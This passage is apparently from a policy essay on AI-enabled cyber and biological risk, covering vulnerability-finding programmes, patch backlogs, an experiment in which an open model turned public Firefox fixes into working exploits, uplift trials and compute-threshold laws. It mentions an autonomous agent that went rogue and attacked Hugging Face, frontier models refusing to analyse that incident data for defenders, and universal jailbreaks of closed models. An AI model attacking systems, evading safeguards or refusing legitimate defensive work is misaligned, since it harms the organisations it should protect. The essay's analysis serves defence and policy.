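Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also fixed the bugs it found, repairing 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering them and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla also employs its own engineers, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically. Few organisations that need protection have all of these advantages.

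Outsiders can't count most of the repairs that other partners made. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, and that those patches never appear in Anthropic's public figures. The figures cover only open-source software, where the results are much worse.

### From report to repair

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. These were the totals on 2 November:

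| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The numbers fall most steeply at the steps that people have to carry out. The security firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the remaining reports are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review.

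VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Its writer, Patrick Garrity, tracks vulnerabilities for VulnCheck, which sells information about them. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and divided that by all 37,966 candidates to get a rate below 0.6%. This rate is too harsh a measure of patching, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But the gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 is a fair complaint. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

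Even by Anthropic's higher count, repairs are falling behind. Between the two reviews, the models found 11,813 more possible flaws and maintainers patched 208, a ratio of about 57 to 1. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the reports already sent. The pace will probably improve, because many of the reports were recent and some won't need a repair.

Maintainers also have to work out which reports matter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed flaws doesn't directly contradict this, because it reflects the outside firms' judgments of the findings they reviewed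 and includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that a maintainer sees no need to fix. Claude's severity ratings are not much help for setting priorities. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. In May it reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that can also propose fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. This suggests paid engineers with authority over the code would help open-source projects more than a better bug-finding model would.

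The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it wouldn't support with details. Anthropic had a reason to delay publishing details, since disclosing a flaw before users have the fix helps attackers. It also has a commercial interest in its model's reputation, and secrecy makes its claims hard to check.

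Open-source repairs had barely begun when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, ending defenders' head start. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It was weaker on longer operations. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. By early September, maintainers had patched 421 of the 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities Anthropic's models had found by then, or 1.6%.

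A flaw does no harm while only defenders know about it, but others may find it too. Anthropic's ledger contained two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity thinks the number rose because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover it. If other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers probably can as well. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The usual period is 90 days. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but their users will be worse off if the details are published before the patch.

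### More recorded flaws, and a steady share exploited

Organisations well beyond Anthropic are also finding many more vulnerabilities. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new entries for the year in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Later that month, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total had passed 100,000. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

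Because the share of flaws exploited held steady while the total doubled, the number exploited has doubled too. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws would be exploited, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Security teams have to deal with the number, so the steady percentage is less comforting than it sounds. A rise in recorded flaws isn't necessarily bad, though, because most of them existed before anyone recorded them, and a flaw with a patch is safer than one known only to a criminal.

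VulnCheck has traced 442 of the catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but attacks would also be rare if defenders learned of the flaws first and repaired them. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. The difference could be chance, and some of the flaws are too recent for attackers to have made much use of them.

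### Fixes that users don't have yet

Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they send the update to users, and an attacker who reads the fix can infer the flaw. Exploiting this delay, called the patch gap, used to take considerable expertise, so few attackers could do it.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do this for Firefox. The experiment imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The model had only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt in an offline test environment. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt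 took 12 hours. Each time, it produced a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in that version.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and running preliminary experiments. A criminal group would have to do some of this too, but could reuse the setup for every later release. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and the fix should make similar attacks harder.

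The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 there as well. Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better prompts or a stronger open model. They do show that a downloadable model can sometimes build an attack before the update arrives, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They draw no conclusions about the overall balance between attack and defence.

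More frequent updates are an obvious response, and simple arithmetic shows how much they could help. Suppose that developers publish fixes at random times, that each fix ships with the next release, that releases come every T days, and that an attacker needs t days to build an attack. If t is less than T, users are exposed for an average of

(T − t)² / 2T days

With releases every four weeks and an attacker who needs two days, the average exposure is about 12 days. Weekly releases, which Firefox and Chrome now have, cut the average to 1.8 days. If better models reduce the attacker's time to 12 hours, the average rises to 3 days even with weekly releases. The formula leaves out people who put off installing updates. Developers could avoid most of the problem by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, but this is awkward for projects whose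 volunteers work in public.

Glasswing makes this more urgent, since attackers can learn where to look from every flaw it helps to repair in open code. A browser that updates itself within a week is safer as a result, but a hospital that tests each update for three months before installing it might not be.

### What attackers have done with open-weight models

Most documented misuse is by people who already knew how to hack. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups also used AI to develop advanced malicious software. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, though DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise.

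This is decent evidence that cheap models let skilled groups attack more often. It doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused, because a government could also have hired more hackers or given them more targets. And it doesn't show that a novice can now do what used to take a professional team, which is the danger that most worries people who favour a fixed-capability target.

A run of critical vulnerabilities in popular software then became public within weeks, a period known as "Black October". One pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and a leak forced the developers to schedule emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Attackers hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government,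 according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). The hackers had links to China. Skilled hackers can exploit a leaked flaw without help from AI, so the episode is clearer evidence of the harm from slow patching than of what open models have changed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim, but nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the expense and turbulence ahead. He thinks little separates a world where technology companies have to work extra hard on security from one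 where public infrastructure goes down. He also notes that an attack takes more than a flaw. The person who built Epoch AI's web page, for example, would still have to get victims to visit it.

A month or two is a short trial, and harm from open models is unusually hard to see. A company has a record of misuse on its own servers and can publish it, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware leaves no such record, and investigators may find only the finished malware. The documented cases therefore probably understate how much attackers use open models, by an unknown amount.

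The best-known use of an open model in a real incident was defensive. In July, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology attacked Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-source AI. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to contain the agent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reports that leading American models had refused to analyse the data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. That article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but it relayed a Reuters report based on Hugging Face's own account.

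### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Model refusals matter in biology as well as in hacking. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology questions whose answers could be used for medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both subjects, and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete that part of the evaluation.

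Closed models aren't secure either. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A company can block a jailbreak it knows about, but only on its own servers.

SaferAI's result concerns what a model will answer, but good answers may not be enough to get a beginner through an experiment. Controlled trials test this more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Everyone attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus.

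Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, about four people and five, completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing the whole sequence. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

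AI has helped novices much more with biology problems solved at a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on such problems as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them, was still a barrier in 2025, even for people who knew the correct procedure.

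That barrier may have weakened since the laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025. Open models trail the frontier by well under a year, so anyone can now download better ones. A newer model might be better at spotting a mistake from a photograph or explaining why an experiment failed. Only another trial can show whether this helps more novices finish, and it would need many more participants or an easier sequence to measure the effect.

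### Epidemics in weeks, vaccines in months

Amodei worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. In the July statement Anthropic published, he suggested that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. He wrote that defence takes several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as the example. He presented this as a worry to resolve through testing, not as an established fact. The laboratory trial is some evidence that weaponisation would not be quick, at least for novices using 2025 models.

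The concern about timing applies whether an attack is easy or hard to carry out. If an outbreak doubles every five days and nothing slows it, ten cases become more than ten million in 100 days. Drug companies produced the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, far faster than any earlier vaccine, but most of the world waited much longer for doses. If work on a vaccine starts only after the attack, the vaccine will come too late for the first wave.

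Other measures can work sooner and don't depend on which model the attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

Screening has two weaknesses. The first is that a patient attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so covering 95% of suppliers stops far fewer than 95% of determined attackers. Covering the rest takes a legal requirement in every country with a supplier. The second is that AI can help disguise an order. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins. An update then caught most of them, so screening can be repaired too, but it needs continued testing.

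Protective equipment is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which disease is coming. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. For R = 3 that is two-thirds. Good respirators and clean indoor air could contribute a large part of it on the first day, if a government has already bought them and people use them. Monitoring helps by bringing that first day forward. With cases doubling every five days, finding the outbreak 25 days earlier means finding it when it is a thirty-second of the size.

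These measures reduce Amodei's asymmetry but don't eliminate it. They limit the damage while scientists develop a vaccine, and they have to be in place before an outbreak. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos describes a similar imbalance in computing, where a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Biological defense is also slowed by manufacturing, because factories can't make a billion respirators in the month when demand surges.

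### When a better model can protect against a weaker one

It is tempting to conclude that the frontier will protect everyone, since defenders can always have a better model than someone with a free download. For software, this works if defenders can finish the whole job before attackers catch up:

time to find + time to report + time to repair + time to install < capability lag

Better models have made finding software flaws much faster. Repairing a serious open-source bug takes about two weeks once a maintainer starts, and installing the fix can take much longer. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that organisations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to an October headline in *Infosecurity Magazine*. Two weeks plus three months would just fit within a lag of four to seven months if every report went out on the day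 the model found the flaw. But Anthropic had more than 31,000 candidate flaws still waiting for outside review in November, so for most of the open-source flaws, time ran out before anyone had written the report.

Defenders also have to find the flaws that attackers will find, and one thorough search isn't enough. Mozilla had better access to Mythos Preview than almost anyone and fixed hundreds of bugs, yet in the autumn GLM-5.3 could still attack Firefox, partly through a flaw that was not in any published fix. In November OpenAI announced that a newer model had found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. If each generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will have to repeat the search every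 few months, which will favor those who can afford it.

Frontier models can help defenders detect attacks as they happen, without waiting for software to be patched. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Defenders need access to the model and permission to use it on hostile material. Most organisations don't yet have access, and Hugging Face had trouble with permission. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and later added 150 organisations. In October it reorganised access into three tiers, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Restricting access enough to keep criminals out for six months also excludes most water companies.

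An organisation that gets access still has to put it to use. A public hospital may need a budget, a tender and a contract before it can buy a security product, and then someone to run it. Much of the equipment in a hospital or a power station runs old software that only the original manufacturer can change, if that company still exists. The best available defence for such equipment may be to disconnect it from the internet and keep good backups, neither of which needs AI.

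Better models can do much less to speed up the physical parts of biological defence. Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. If a model had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have got it only two days sooner. Amdahl's law applies here too, because speeding up a small part of a job hardly shortens the whole job. AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail, helping to plan trials or designing vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. The trials would still need volunteers and months of observation, and the factories would still need equipment.

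A frontier model may therefore be most useful to biological defence as a warning. If an uplift trial shows that novices can finish the work with the newest model, a government can expect an open model to offer similar help within about a year. That is long enough to extend DNA screening to the remaining suppliers and get respirators from existing factories. New factories would take longer, so construction would have to start before the trial gave a clear answer.

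## What compute thresholds catch and miss

A frontier model can serve as an early warning only if its developer has to test it and report the results. Most laws that require this apply to developers based on training compute. A compute threshold works like the income above which people must file a tax return. Developers who cross it have to test and report, but crossing it isn't an offence, and the results may show nothing harmful.

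Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it in advance from two numbers. For a language model,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney explain in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). A model that uses 100 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A single A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2020, would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations at full speed.

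### The triggers now in law

| Law | Who owes the duties | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days |
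| New York RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and a disclosure statement to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

In Europe, crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model meets the underlying test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). It can then contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general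 purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also apply the same classification to an equally capable model that took less compute. Companies had until August 2026 to comply (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) targets frontier systems and leaves cheap capability for later. In its findings, California's legislators call for a law that tracks the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also concede that models from those companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

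A developer that crosses California's compute threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

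New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

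Illinois added a requirement that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), would let auditors see unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law, a legal right METR did not have at Anthropic.

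The US federal government has no binding threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order created only a voluntary arrangement to give officials early access to new models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none has become law.

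A proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Amodei compares this with how aviation authorities test aircraft. The proposal uses the European law's compute threshold, but its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt many of the companies that law covers.

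### Why a fixed number follows neither trend

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model that took C operations, that the law draws its line at T, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. Developers can train an equally capable model below the line after

years = log(C / T) / log g

If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes fewer than 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). The table gives the same calculation for other rates and for a capability that first appears in a run the size of Grok 4's.

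| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from 10²⁶ to below the EU line of 10²⁵ | Years from 5 × 10²⁶ to below the US states' line of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency improves twofold to sixfold each year, so even on the cautious assumptions, a fixed compute threshold stops catching models with a given capability within a few years.

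Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months of Grok 4's release. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5, which scored about as well, took only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was above the European threshold but was not a "frontier model" under California's definition. OpenAI's own count might be higher.

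Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more and more developers. If everyone's training runs grow fivefold a year, a company whose runs are now a hundredth the size of the leader's will match the leader's current runs in just under three years. Cheaper chips also let new companies cross the threshold without spending more. At the prices in the worked example near the start, 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, that many operations will cost about $1.4 million five years later.

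A fixed threshold can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for the other. In Europe, a company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model has duties unless it can rebut the presumption, while the developer of Kimi K2.5 has them only if the Commission designates the model.

Lawmakers foresaw some of this. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). In February 2026, LexisNexis reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory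 threshold a looming test*, 2026). Taking three years to revise a threshold is too slow when efficiency gains shift the corresponding capability by a factor of ten in two years.

California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions still apply to frontier models. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

### Thresholds as a first filter

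The most careful defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as an initial filter. It argues that the developer of a model above the threshold should have to notify the government and evaluate the model. The evaluation results, not the amount of compute, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards from the start, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

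The main argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before a model exists. Regulators can't test the model at that stage, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it is about to use, and the company renting out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Developers also can't easily avoid a threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods that usually produces a weaker model. A high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford that much compute.

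*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, adds that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Nobody could have written that ability into a law beforehand, but a duty to examine every very large model closely would have caught it. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect how the tests score answers, but the article argues that a sharp cut-off is often what matters, since a nearly correct answer can be useless.

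How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what the law requires of the companies it catches. If a company with a harmless model has to send a letter and run some tests it would have run anyway, a false alarm does little harm. If the company needs a licence before it can start training, a false alarm could delay it by a year. The state laws are closer to the first case, since they mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. But missing a model does as much harm under a light law as under a strict one, and a threshold that catches only large training runs will miss most of the models that concern people who want to regulate a fixed level of capability.

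### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticizes inferring a model's capability from its training compute and its danger from its capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on her essay, argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs all raise capability without a matching rise in training compute. It adds that the danger from a capable model depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as the data it learned from, its developer's safety work and where people use it. A threshold could therefore waste officials' time on harmless large models and encourage developers to stay just below it.

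The primer notes that Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took roughly 5 times as much training compute, not 22 times. Compute predicts capability better than parameter count does, but Llama-3 8B still outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute.

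The primer also complained that probably no existing model met the thresholds, so the law would overlook present risks. Less than two years later, Bertuzzi worried that too many models would meet them. Both complaints may have been fair at the time, which illustrates how quickly the effect of a fixed threshold can change.

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's case but reply that she misdescribes what the thresholds are for, since neither the European law nor the American order used compute to measure danger directly. That answers her second objection fairly well, but her first is harder to dismiss, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is never sent on for a better test.

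In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball is more concerned with the effects of thresholds over time. He argues that banking law can reasonably impose stricter rules on banks with more capital because banks generally want to grow. AI developers want capable models, but compute is a cost to them, so they will always try to get the same result with less, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

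Ball argues that if governments keep raising the compute threshold to match the frontier, the law will cover only the largest companies, which he thinks already test their models seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability below it. If governments leave the threshold unchanged, he expects much of the industry to eventually fall under rules meant for a handful of companies. He would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models and rely instead on existing law, technical standards and guidance on testing.

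Ball would still let governments keep reporting requirements for frontier-scale training. This puts him closer to Heim and Koessler than his essay's title suggests, since all three would have the largest developers tell the government what they are doing. They differ mainly on whether evaluations should also be compulsory. Ball wrote before AI companies had models like Mythos, and his prediction about efficiency has held up much better than the argument that the largest companies already do evaluations. That argument is weaker now that a company can redact most of the evidence an outside evaluator found most useful.

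Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as gradual and distinguish them from deliberate evasion. The gains are gradual on average, which gives a regulator time to adjust the threshold, but that is less reassuring if the regulator doesn't adjust it.

### What happens after the main training run

The link between training compute and capability was always loose, and later stages of a model's life loosen it further.

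Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of material, takes little compute for what it achieves. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14%. Combined with other improvements made after the main run, fine-tuning could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations might then perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more.

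Some have advised leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, because it adds little to the total and developers repeat it often. European and Californian law both include it. The case for including it has since become stronger, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, but a compute count still misses large capability gains that take few operations.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵ operations, far more than most modifications need. A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would also cover thousands of firms that adapt a model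 to answer customers' emails.

Distillation is even harder to capture in a count of operations. Under the AI Act's recitals, a model's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. In the earlier example, a follower bought ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. If that model uses 100 billion parameters, producing those tokens takes 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 2 × 10²¹ operations. This adds one five-thousandth of the European threshold to the follower's total. Most of the compute went into training the stronger model, which the follower didn't have to do.

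Inference compute creates two separate gaps. The first is that a model can do better simply by working longer on each problem. Suppose that a small model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and that it can tell when it has succeeded. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰

or about 88%. Someone who pays for 20 attempts gets the results of a much better model, and no training happened. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that can search and check at length. The gain depends on having a reliable way to check answers. An attack on software often provides one, since it either gets in or doesn't. A proposed laboratory procedure doesn't, at least until someone tries it.

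The second gap is that training thresholds ignore the size of a deployment. Suppose a company runs the model from the start of this section, which was trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, on a million chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, the company would perform as many operations in 25 hours as the whole training run took. The owner of an eight-chip server would need about 350 years. A training threshold treats the two deployments the same, though the difference in scale is most of what matters to someone worried about loss of control or a seizure of power.

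### A line that moves

If the aim is to watch the frontier, the obvious fix is to raise the threshold. To keep pace at current growth rates, California would have to multiply its threshold by five each year, from 10²⁶ in 2026 to more than 10²⁸ in 2029. A government could avoid constant amendments, and still regulate only a few companies, by covering any model within, say, a factor of ten of the largest known training run. But developers would then have to know the size of their rivals' runs, which companies increasingly keep secret. Under California's law, the officials who review its definitions should prefer ones that let developers tell before training whether they are covered, which favours a published number.

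A rising compute threshold also fails when the best model isn't the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5 may be an example. The European Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute, which is a useful backstop, but it has to notice the model first.

To keep tracking a fixed capability, a compute threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler give efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold, but they also give reasons to raise it: models above it may prove harmless, society may become better at withstanding attacks, and cheaper compute may cause the law to cover too many small organisations.

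The last of these grows quickly. In the worked example near the start, the cost of a given capability fell from $100 million to $1.35 million in three years. Suppose that ten organisations can spend $100 million on training, and that the number able to spend a given sum doubles whenever the sum halves, which is roughly the pattern company sizes follow. After three years, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would cover 27 organisations, because chips are cheaper, while one that falls with efficiency would cover about 740. If supervising each organisation takes five officials, the falling threshold would require the agency to grow from 50 people to 3,700. Most of the new developers would be too small to have a compliance department. Some would be abroad, and others would be individuals who publish under a pseudonym.

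The agency would also have to know how far to lower the threshold. If efficiency doubles each year, the right threshold after three years is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, it is 10²³, less than the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Because the rate is so uncertain, an agency would probably either miss the capability it cared about or regulate many people unnecessarily.

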